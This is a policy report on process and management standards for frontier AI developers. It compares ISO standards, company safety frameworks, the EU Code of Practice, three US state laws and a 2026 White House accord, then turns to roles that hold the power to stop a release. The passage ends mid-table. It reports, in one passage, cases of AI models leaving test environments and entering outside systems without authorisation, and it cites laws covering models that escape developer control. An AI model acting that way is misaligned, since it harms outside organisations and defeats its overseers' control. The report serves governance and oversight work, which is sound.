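# Process and management standards for frontier AI: what they should contain and which states should agree on them

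## What process and management standards are

A process and management standard is an agreed text that sets out how an organisation must run its work: who decides, what they review first, what they write down, who checks, and what happens when something goes wrong. Suppose a company has trained a new AI model and wants to release it. A performance standard, which sets out how a product must perform in a test, could require the model to refuse at least 99 of 100 requests for help with making a nerve agent. A process and management standard could require the company's head of safety to see the result of that test, in writing, two weeks before the release, and could bar the product team from deciding alone whether the release goes ahead. These rules apply to the company whatever the test is and whatever the model scores.

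### The five types of standard

People use the word "standard" for very different documents. In a 2024 article for UNESCO, Florian Ostmann and Christopher Thomas sorted them by purpose into five types. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a policy brief, applied their scheme to frontier AI, roughly the most capable general-purpose models of the day. AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance*, a British guide, defines the same five types.

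| Type | What it fixes | A frontier AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational and terminology | Shared words and definitions | One definition of "safety incident" for all developers |
| Process and management | How an organisation does its work | A plan for responding to an incident, with a named person in charge |
| Measurement | Reference points on which tests rest | An agreed way to count the computation that goes into training a model |
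| Product testing and performance | Test methods and the result a product must reach | A set test of how far a model helps with biological weapons, with a maximum score for release |
| Interface and networking | How systems connect | A common connection through which an outside evaluator can run the same tests on any developer's model |

The distinctions between these kinds of standard are not all firm. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* merges measurement with product testing because the two overlap so much for frontier AI. The distinction between process and performance matters more to a drafter, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has applied it strictly. Under the procedures in ISO/IEC (2021), a management system standard may not contain test methods or performance levels for the products of the organisation using it. ISO has since replaced those procedures, but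 according to its summary of the new edition, ISO (2026), the part on management system standards leaves current practice unchanged.

Under this rule, an ISO-style standard could require an AI developer to set a capability threshold, a level of model ability that triggers stated safeguards or a halt. It could also require the developer to give reasons for the threshold and keep them on file. It could not specify where the threshold lies, so two developers could both conform while accepting very different levels of danger. States that write their own text outside ISO can combine process rules with limits.

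### Plan, do, check, act

Management standards describe a management system, which consists of the policies, roles, procedures and records by which an organisation pursues an aim and corrects itself. Most are based on a four-part cycle. In a guidance paper on ISO 9001, its quality management standard, ISO (2019) breaks this cycle into twelve steps, eight of which belong to planning.

Applied to a frontier developer, the cycle might run as follows.

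1. **Plan.** The company decides that biosecurity specialists must review certain test results before every release. It names one person who answers for the review. It settles what goes in (the results and a description of how staff ran the tests), what comes out (a signed decision), what to record, and how to tell whether the review works.
2. **Do.** The company carries out the review for its next models and gives the reviewers the time and staff that the plan calls for.
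3. **Check.** An auditor compares the records with the plan. In one release out of four, the reviewers received the results the day after launch. This is a nonconformity, a failure to do what the standard or the company's own procedure requires.
4. **Act.** The company looks for the root cause. ISO's guidance warns that the cause of a failure may sit in a different process from the failure itself, and so it proves here: the sales team had fixed the launch date without looking at the testing schedule. The company changes how it sets launch dates, and the cycle starts again.

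Reminding the reviewers to be quicker would have fixed nothing, and the plan-do-check-act cycle exists largely to stop organisations from settling for that sort of repair. But the cycle has a gap, because top management chooses the objectives that the later steps measure the organisation against. A company with a lax objective can therefore still carry out every step perfectly.

### Why drafters turn to process rules

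For some products, a standard can specify what result counts as safe. A testing standard for medical devices, for example, can set the accuracy a device must reach to count as safe for use (AI Standards Hub). Nobody can yet write an equivalent standard for a frontier model. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) lists reasons including that AI systems behave partly at random, that they depend on their data, and that methods for evaluating them are immature.

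The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) faced the same difficulty. It recommended that developers tie their risk thresholds to observations specific enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed a threshold. But it acknowledged that no set of such observations was likely to detect every identified risk reliably enough. Developers might therefore also weigh other evidence, such as odd findings from exploratory work, expert forecasts and warnings from other companies.

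Weighing evidence of that sort takes judgement. A drafter cannot set a pass mark for it, but can specify who makes the judgement, what they must see first, who may object, and where the reasons are recorded. This is the main argument for process rules, and it is a good one. A lesser argument is that process rules are likely to last longer. A test written for this year's models may be useless for next year's, while a rule that someone independent must see the results will probably still make sense.

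However, a company can follow every process rule and still release a dangerous model if the people making the decision judge badly or are too eager to release it. Process rules also don't remove the need for tests, since a reviewer has little to review without decent results. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, includes the argument that high-level management and process standards suit well-established problems, and that trying to codify every frontier risk would be a mistake. This argument only partly supports process standards for frontier AI, because a standard for frontier developers has to cover both well-established problems, such as keeping records and running a review, and less established ones, such as deciding how much added risk of a pandemic is too much.

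### Frontier AI, safety frameworks and internal deployment

A standard needs a scope, and "frontier AI" has two definitions that can cover different models. In 2023, the UK government defined it as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* follows an earlier paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues in defining it as highly capable foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many uses) that could have sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

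Under the UK definition, a model drops out of scope once rivals overtake it, even though it is as dangerous as before. Under the definition based on danger, it stays in scope, but someone has to assess a model before anyone knows whether the assessment rules apply to it. A workable definition combines the two by covering the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which may be capable enough to cause severe harm to the public.

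A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tracks, at what level it acts, and what it then does. The idea got its common form from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024 and whose text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an archive of AI policy documents. Signatories promised to do the following:

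- assess the risks of their models across the whole life cycle, including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain how they chose them;
- state how they will keep risk within those thresholds, and what they will do if a model reaches one;
- go on developing or deploying a model only if the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after safeguards, stays below the threshold, and in the extreme not develop or deploy it at all;
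- assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to carry all this out;
- publish how they are doing it, with exceptions for information that would increase risk or give away sensitive commercial secrets, and share more detail with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

The commitments are mostly process rules. They require a company to have risk criteria, which are levels fixed in advance for judging whether a risk is acceptable. The company chooses these levels, with input from governments "as appropriate".

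Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model in its own work, often before any public release. Engineers might have a new model write code or run experiments for months while customers still use the old one. The UK paper noted that a high-risk model can do harm without ever going on sale, if it is leaked or stolen, or during internal deployment. A standard whose duties begin at public release would therefore start too late. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic reported four recent cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from the company's test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Those cases arose in testing, not in everyday internal use, but they show that a model can affect outsiders before any customer uses it.

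### Who writes standards

In the formal sense, a standard is a document that experts and interested parties develop by consensus and a recognised body approves. The best-established of these bodies for AI are ISO and its sister organisation for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Both are private organisations with one member per country. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* reports that in August 2024 their joint committee on AI had 39 participating countries, 31 published standards and 35 in preparation.

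Among Europe's regional counterparts, CEN and CENELEC do most of the standards work on AI. National bodies such as the British Standards Institution send delegations to the international and European committees. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, an independent association whose participants are disproportionately American, writes its own standards, as do industry consortia. NIST, the US federal standards agency, described the American system in a 2024 plan as led by the private sector, with the federal government as one participant among many.

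Standards are developed in a similar way everywhere, and the process is slow. AI Standards Hub lists six stages: a proposal, drafting by a working group, comments and a vote, final approval, publication, and later review, generally at least once every five years. Under rules that took effect on 5 October 2026, ISO requires projects to reach approval within 36 months and allows international standards one extension of up to 12 more. The 36-month limit is about as long as the time between the first government list of frontier AI processes and the White House Accord of 2026.

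AI safety institutes, a newer kind of participant, are state bodies whose technical staff test advanced AI and advise on its safety. Their official names vary; the American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center*. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* argues that they could supply the technical knowledge that the ISO and IEC committee lacks. The committee's members are mostly generalist standards organisations that depend on domestic stakeholders for this knowledge, which gives industry an opening to capture the process. The institutes could advise those members, or write standards themselves within a small group of like-minded states. In 2024, however, most institutes, including the British one, had no mandate to set standards and would have needed new powers and more staff.

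### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

A standard published by a standards body is voluntary, but it gains legal force when a law or contract cites it.

The European Union has the most developed legal route, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes. The Commission asks two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to turn a law's requirements into technical specifications. They draft a standard, and the Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A product that complies with the cited standard then has a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the authorities must presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise. The standards now being prepared under the EU's AI Act focus on high-risk AI systems. For general-purpose models, companies have the EU Code of Practice, which is voluntary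 and carries no such presumption. An existing international standard does not automatically carry it either. The Commission has asked for a new standard on quality management because the goals of ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, do not match the Act's.

Business groups tend to like this arrangement. The International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025) argues that governments that cite standards avoid writing their own technical requirements, which can add costs. But citing standards also gives part of the lawmaking to private committees in which industry has strong influence. ISO and IEC also fund themselves partly by selling their standards, so people may have to pay to read a text that has legal effect.

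World trade law also gives international standards legal weight, because the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade grants them a special status. ISO/IEC (2026) lists the six principles that determine whether a standard counts as international, including openness and consensus. A text that a few states negotiate among themselves might not qualify.

A ministry or a bank can make conformity with a standard a condition of its contract with a developer, and a developer that then departs from it is in breach. The buyer will want proof of conformity, which an audit can provide. ISO's *What’s the difference between A 'Type A' and 'Type B' MSS?* distinguishes internal (first-party) audits from external ones, which are either second-party (typically by a customer) or third-party (by an independent body). Only a third-party audit can lead to a certificate, and only if the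 standard contains requirements, not just recommendations.

### From the 2023 list to the 2026 accord

A UK government paper published on 27 October 2023, a few days before an international summit on AI safety in Britain, was the first government overview of processes for frontier AI. It listed nine: scaling up capability responsibly, with thresholds and safeguards fixed in advance; evaluating models and attacking them to find faults; reporting and sharing information; security, including for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model; a channel for outsiders to report vulnerabilities; labels for AI-generated material; research on risks; monitoring for misuse; and checks on training data. Leading companies had already committed to six of these in July 2023. The government presented the nine as options and did not recommend or require any combination. The Seoul commitments followed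 on 21 May 2024, signed by sixteen companies from places including the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe. Signatories without a published safety framework were to produce one before the next summit, in France, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. More organisations had joined by February 2025, as the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) notes. Company frameworks came next, then the EU Code of Practice and laws in American states such as California and New York. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In December they agreed to hire their outside auditors by the end of the year, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

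## Existing texts a drafter can start from

Drafters of a frontier AI standard can borrow much of their wording from existing texts. ISO and IEC have general standards on managing AI and managing risk, the EU has a code for the most capable models, three American states have laws on frontier developers, and six companies have signed a one-page accord with the US president. The ISO texts contain almost nothing specific to frontier AI. Most of the newer texts leave the hard choices to the companies, and the EU's code is the main exception.

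### ISO/IEC 42001 and the risk management standards

ISO/IEC 42001, which the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system. It covers any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, so a hospital with a scheduling tool and a frontier developer can both hold a certificate. It is voluntary. The first three clauses deal with scope, references and terms, and the requirements follow in the other seven:

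- **Clause 4, context:** the organisation works out what affects its use of AI and who has an interest in it, then sets the boundaries of its management system.
- **Clause 5, leadership:** top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities.
- **Clause 6, planning:** the organisation sets risk criteria, plans how to assess and treat risks, plans how to assess the effects of its systems on people and society, and sets objectives.
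- **Clause 7, support:** it provides resources, competent staff and documents.
- **Clause 8, operation:** it carries out the plans, and repeats the assessments at planned intervals and after significant changes.
- **Clause 9, performance evaluation:** it measures results, runs internal audits, and puts the findings before top management.
- **Clause 10, improvement:** it corrects nonconformities and keeps improving the system.

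An annex adds 38 controls under nine headings, including data, the life cycle of AI systems and dealings with suppliers. The organisation compares its own controls with this list and writes a statement of applicability, which records the controls it has adopted and its reasons for leaving out the rest.

The organisation also decides what its management system covers, so a developer could hold a valid certificate for the work around its customer chatbot while the team training its next model falls outside the certificate's scope. Anyone who relies on a certificate should therefore read its stated scope and ask for the statement of applicability.

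ISO 31000 (2018) and ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) deal only with risk management. ISO 31000 applies to any risk in any organisation. ISO/IEC 23894 adapts it to AI and adds annexes on sources of AI risk and on the AI life cycle. Both give guidance and contain no requirements, so an auditor cannot certify a company against either.

They share one process. The company first settles its scope, context and risk criteria. It then identifies risks, analyses how likely and how serious each one is, and compares the result with the criteria. If a risk is too high, the company treats it by removing its source, making the harm less likely or limiting the damage. Throughout, it consults the people concerned, monitors the results and keeps records.

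### How company frameworks compare with ISO's standards

Companies wrote their safety frameworks largely outside this tradition. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894. It also draws on ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers how to address safety in standards, and ISO 14971, which covers risk management for medical devices. It mostly omits ISO/IEC 42001 because risk management is only one part of that standard. The comparison covers overall risk management, the setting of criteria, and the four steps of risk identification, analysis, evaluation and treatment.

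The most important gap for a drafter is that AI companies' frameworks tend not to define risk. ISO 14971 defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and ISO 31000 defines it more broadly as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. OpenAI's framework refers to marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline, and other frameworks seem to assume the same thing without stating it. The choice of baseline matters a great deal because, if a company compares its model with rival models already on sale, each new release may add only a little risk while the total keeps growing.

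The thresholds have the same problem. They usually describe what a model can do, and the frameworks rarely connect this to the likelihood or severity of harm. Aviation's criterion, by contrast, is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,155 years of continuous flying. The company thresholds are mostly qualitative scenarios, and Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether a tier for biological weapons meant the same level of risk as the matching tier for automated AI research. The frameworks also gave few reasons for their thresholds. Anthropic was among the most explicit, having loosely modelled its levels on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms.

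The memo points to several other things that companies could take from the standards:

- **A search for risks.** Most frameworks start from a fixed list of dangers. ISO 31000 directs an organisation to look at sources of risk, possible events, the people who might suffer, and the limits of its own knowledge.
- **More than one method of analysis.** The frameworks depend heavily on model evaluations. Several mention threat modelling, which works through how someone might use a model to cause a catastrophe, but companies rarely publish the results or explain how they combine them with test scores.
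- **Care with comparisons.** Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer that reuses the risk analysis of a similar device must first work out systematically what the differences could do. Meta and Anthropic use comparisons with other models to decide how much testing a new one needs, and it is unclear whether they take this step.
- **Two judgements of risk.** Guide 51 calls for one judgement before safeguards and another after them. Microsoft's framework has both, but this is uncommon.
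- **A plan for safeguards.** Standards expect a company to justify its safeguards, say how it will put them in place, check that they work and decide whether the residual risk is acceptable. They also stress adequate resources for all this, which most frameworks leave vague or omit.

Drafters could improve the standards just as much by borrowing from the companies' frameworks. ISO 31000 lists possible responses to a risk, such as doing nothing or analysing it further, but does not tie them to particular findings. Meta's framework ties levels of risk to three outcomes: stop development, do not release, or release. Anthropic's ties each capability threshold to a set of safeguards. Some frameworks also use triggers to decide when a more thorough assessment is needed. Microsoft, for example, first checks for leading indicators of a dangerous capability and assesses the model in depth only if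 it finds them.

Other practices in the frameworks suit frontier models better than the ISO texts do. Google tests models with extra tools and software so that the results reflect what people are likely to build with them. Several companies provide for testing by outsiders, which is rare in risk management standards, or for reporting serious incidents, which neither ISO 31000 nor ISO/IEC 23894 explicitly covers. They also name safeguards that the ISO texts mostly lack, such as misuse filters and staged release.

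The frameworks' other advantage is that a company can rewrite its own whenever it likes, while an ISO standard takes years to change. But a company can also loosen its rules as fast as it can tighten them.

The comparison rests on documents published as of 2025, and Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that companies may do more internally. The aviation example also makes the standards look somewhat better than they should, because regulators can check an accident rate against a huge number of flights, while nobody has a comparable record for pandemics started with the help of AI. A numerical limit on that risk would rest mostly on guesswork. Still, a standard could require a company to define risk, estimate likelihood and severity as well as it can, and state how unsure it is. These steps don't need accident data, and they would let outsiders compare companies' thresholds.

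### Industry bodies that are filling in the detail

Industry groups have begun to write some of the missing material. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, published a brief on the components of safety frameworks in November 2024 and announced a series of technical reports on the subject in April 2025. Its papers are not binding, but they are a good source of vocabulary that developers already use.

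OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the Appia Foundation as a body, hosted by the Linux Foundation, that will turn international standards and established frameworks into practical criteria for assessors. For instance, ISO/IEC 42001 requires competent staff, and an Appia specification might list the evidence of competence that an assessor should ask for. The specifications are meant to be open and modular, and to cover infrastructure and applications as well as models.

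Such criteria would save a drafter a lot of work and help two assessors reach the same verdict on the same company. But OpenAI helped found both bodies, and developers who write the criteria have a reason to base them on what they already do. A state that adopts these criteria should check them against its own view of the risks.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, in July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models. Its safety and security chapter is only for providers of models with "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

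The safety and security chapter contains ten commitments. A signatory agrees to:

1. write, apply and update a safety and security framework;
2. identify systemic risks;
3. analyse them;
4. decide whether they are acceptable;
5. put safety measures in place;
6. secure its models against theft and tampering;
7. report to the Commission's AI Office on each model;
8. allocate responsibility for systemic risk within the company;
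9. track and report serious incidents;
10. keep further records and publish some information.

Commitments 2 to 6 roughly follow ISO's sequence from identification to treatment, and the measures under them are specific to frontier models. The chapter therefore already combines the two traditions much as the Ziosi memo recommends. It leaves open the large question of how much risk is acceptable, which each company still decides for itself.

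Signing the Code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they meet the Act's binding duties. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta did not sign any of it, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

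The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also restrict a model's market access. Its fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

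The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. The first covered safety, security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. The Commission has not named the companies that received it, though they reportedly include developers of some of the most advanced models. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Such requests are a preliminary step. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

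Formal European standards are much further behind. The AI Act lets providers of general-purpose models rely on a code of practice until there is a harmonised standard, which is one that CEN or CENELEC writes at the Commission's request. The two bodies are still working on standards for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or in medical devices. They released a draft on quality management, prEN 18286, for public comment in October 2025.

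The EU has since postponed the rules those standards support, partly because the standards were late. The rules for high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. A drafter who wants European wording on frontier models should therefore use the Code.

### The three American state laws

California passed the first of these laws, SB 53, in September 2025. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and rewrote it in March 2026 to match California's more closely. Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, became the third when the governor signed it on 6 July 2026. Colorado's AI Act belongs to a separate group. It covers systems that help make decisions about individual consumers, such as those about lending or housing, according to National Law Review's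 *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

The three frontier laws share most of their wording. They cover anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, and put the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

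| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Body that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
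| Main addition | Pattern for the other two | Broad power to write further rules | Yearly independent audit |

Each law centres on the developer's own safety framework, which a large developer must write, publish and follow. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the framework must cover ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, review before deployment or extensive internal use, the security of model weights, internal governance and the risks of internal deployment. SB 53 does not set the thresholds itself. A company that breaks its own framework is liable to a penalty, which only the state's attorney general can pursue in court.

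This is a simple way to give a safety framework legal force, and it spares legislators from setting technical limits they might get wrong. But it also encourages companies to promise less so that they have less to breach. The list of ten topics limits this only somewhat, since SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each one. The version published by the New York State Senate goes further, requiring a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten topics.

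The first topic on the list is how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice. If a group of states agreed on a common standard for frontier AI, the three laws as they stand would probably require large developers to explain publicly what they had done with it, but would not require them to adopt it.

The scope has gaps. A company with less than $500 million in revenue can train a model above the threshold and still have only the lighter duties, such as a basic transparency report. A dangerous model might also fall below 10^26 operations as training becomes more efficient. California's legislators noted that smaller companies or models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future, and from 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. Even so, Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety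 Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* puts the number of models in scope at a handful today, with projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

The penalties in New York and Illinois are much smaller than the EU's. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined 3% of it, or $600 million, in the EU, which is 200 times the largest penalty for a single violation in either state.

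Federal action could also weaken or remove the state laws. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that New York's and California's laws could be prime targets of an executive order from President Trump, which directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome" national standard. At least one developer is treating the three state laws as a national regime. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and, on the day the state's House passed it, published a governance framework designed to fit all three.

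### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence takes its name from the Trump administration's term for AI. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the EU Code, are not among the signatories. The commitments cover companies that train and deploy frontier models, and they describe four layers of control:

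1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and whether the model breaks into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

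The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review notes that it provides for no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. The signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time, and agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. A federal AI task force, which Trump announced on 4 October, is due to report on risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

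At a meeting on 3 December 2026, officials and the six companies set a timetable. CNA (2026) reported that by 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put the internal controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have their board committees review compliance by the same date.

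The companies therefore have to hire their auditors at least a month before the minimum standards are due. Until then, an auditor can check whether a company has controls and whether those controls work as the company intends, but has no agreed minimum to compare them with. A standard with detailed requirements would be most useful to the accord at this point.

### Choosing a base text

The table rates each text on the five tasks that a complete standard must cover. "Full" means the text sets duties on the main parts of the task in enough detail for an outsider to check compliance. "Partial" means it covers only some of the task or leaves most of the content to the company. The ratings are judgements about the wording, so a company that follows a thin text conscientiously may still do better than one that does the minimum under a detailed text.

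| Text | Responsibility and power to stop | Risk criteria and review | Records and publication | Audit and outside assessment | Incidents, correction and revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 | Partial | Partial | Partial | Absent | Partial |
| EU Code, safety and security chapter | Full | Full | Full | Partial | Full |
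| California SB 53 | Partial | Partial | Full | Partial | Partial |
| New York RAISE Act | Partial | Partial | Full | Partial | Partial |
| Illinois SB 315 | Partial | Partial | Full | Full | Partial |
| White House Accord | Partial | Absent | Absent | Partial | Partial |

ISO/IEC 42001 has thorough rules on internal audit and corrective action. Its row shows only "partial" for these tasks because the standard does not require an outside assessment or oblige a company to report incidents to the authorities.

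The EU's safety and security chapter is the best base for states writing a new standard for frontier developers, because it is the most comprehensive text and several leading developers have already signed it. The drafters would need to remove the parts that make sense only under the AI Act, take a definition of risk from ISO 14971, and borrow an audit clause from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which requires an outside report on the company's internal controls as well as its compliance.

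A company that sells many AI products and needs a certificate its customers will recognise should start from ISO/IEC 42001 and add the capability thresholds and frontier safeguards that the standard lacks. ISO/IEC 23894 is more useful to the staff who design the company's risk assessment. A legislature that wants something in force within a year could copy SB 53, if the developers it wants to regulate already have frameworks worth enforcing. The accord has too little detail to apply by itself, but Meta and the US president have both signed it, so its four layers may be the easiest starting point for talks that include the United States.

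## Assigning responsibility and the power to stop

Someone at a frontier developer has to be able to stop a training run, an internal deployment or a release, even when stopping will cost the company a lot of money. A standard should specify who that is and make sure the people who find a problem can reach them in time. ISO's risk management standards offer a starting point. Ziosi and colleagues explain that these standards make top management accountable for managing risk and a separate oversight body accountable for overseeing that work. But there is little guidance on fitting these roles to companies as different as Anthropic, which mainly makes frontier AI, and Google, which also makes many other products.

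### Five roles

The table gives one workable version of the roles a standard must require. Companies can use other titles, and a small developer may have to combine some roles, but the challenge function should stay separate from the teams it checks.

| Role | Duties | Reports to | May block | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive who owns the risk | Answers for severe risks; accepts or refuses the residual risk | Chief executive and board committee | Any training run, internal deployment or release | Authority over budgets and launch dates |
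| Teams that build and test | Build the model and its safeguards; test both; report bad results | The executive who owns the risk | Their own work, if it looks unsafe | Specialists, computing power and enough time before launch |
| Challenge function | Looks for faults in the tests and the reasoning; gives a separate written opinion | An executive with no launch targets, plus the board committee directly | A release, until the board committee has ruled on its objection | Its own staff and computing power, and full access to the model |
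| Review committee | Weighs the evidence; makes a recommendation; records dissent | The executive who owns the risk | An incomplete case, by sending it back | Senior members and papers well before the meeting |
| Board committee | Oversees the whole arrangement; rules on unresolved objections | Full board | Any release, and any weakening of the safety framework | Its own advisers and direct access to staff |

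The executive responsible for a risk must control the decisions that create it. If a head of safety answers for the risk while a head of product sets the launch dates, the head of safety will take the blame for someone else's decisions. In a company that mainly makes frontier AI, the responsible executive should be the chief executive or someone with equal authority over launches. In a larger corporate group, it can be the head of the AI division.

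Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves relevant development and deployment decisions, reviews major contracts, oversees resources and receives reports that the company has broken the policy. The same person therefore runs the policy and hears complaints about how it is run. Anthropic limits this problem by letting staff report to another executive instead, and to a board member if the complaint concerns the officer. A standard should go further and require someone other than the officer to investigate complaints.

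Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* requires the Chief AI Officer to make sure the Director of Alignment and Risk has enough people, money and computing power for state-of-the-art risk assessment. This is more specific about resources than most companies' 2025 frameworks were. Computing power belongs on that list because testers compete with researchers for the same chips, and a test with too little computation can understate what a model can do. "Enough" is still hard to audit, so a standard should also require the company to record what the safety staff asked for and what they got.

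The power to stop has to cover models already in use. Suppose the monitoring team discovers at 3 a.m. that users have found a way around the model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. Nobody can convene a committee at that hour, so the employee on duty should have the authority to suspend the service, and should not be penalized if the alarm turns out to be false. Someone more senior can decide later when to restore the service.

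### The three lines model

The three lines model, common in banks and other large companies, divides duties among those who manage a risk, those who oversee them, and an independent internal audit team.

1. **The first line runs the risk.** At a frontier developer this means the teams that train, test, secure and deploy models, together with the executive they answer to. They have to manage the risks of their own work and can't leave that to a safety department.
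2. **The second line oversees and challenges the first.** It sets the company's rules for assessing risk, checks the first line's evidence and objects when the evidence is weak. This is the challenge function in the table.
3. **The third line audits both.** Internal auditors check whether the first two lines do what they are supposed to, and take no part in the decisions they audit. According to Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, they report directly to the board, which protects their independence.

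The board sits above all three lines. Outside auditors and regulators are separate from them.

Suppose a model is three weeks from release, and first-line testers report that it gives a novice little help with making a pathogen. A second-line reviewer notices that they tested it without search tools, which real users would have, and asks them to repeat the test with those tools. This time the model gives more help, so the company adds safeguards and postpones the launch. Six months later, an internal auditor reviews this release and two others, and finds that nobody questioned the test design for the other two. The auditor tells the board, which asks the second line why.

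A team with "safety" in its name may belong to the first line. Researchers who build a filter against misuse are managing part of the risk, so they shouldn't be the only people to judge whether the filter is good enough. Meta has a "Lines of Defense" model, but its Director of Alignment and Risk is responsible for carrying out risk assessments and can also, under one passage of the framework, approve a deployment, which combines first-line and second-line work in one post. The White House Accord's four layers resemble the three lines, except that an outside auditor replaces internal audit.

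The lines-of-defense model has two weaknesses at a frontier developer. The first is that few people can find the flaws in a difficult biology test, and those who can may have helped to design it. A standard can reduce this problem by letting specialists move between lines while barring them from reviewing their own recent work. The second is that people in each line may take less care because they expect another line to catch their mistakes. This is harder to fix with a rule, though it helps if the second line runs some tests itself instead of only reading the first line's reports.

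### How the companies decide now

Companies' published rules differ most in how clearly they name the person who decides. The next table draws on Anthropic's and Meta's policies, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). It also uses OpenAI's (2025) description of the powers of its board's safety committee and the description of Google's review forums in its *Progress Report* (2026).

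| Company | Who makes the final decision | Who can be overruled | What the board is told |
|---|---|---|---|
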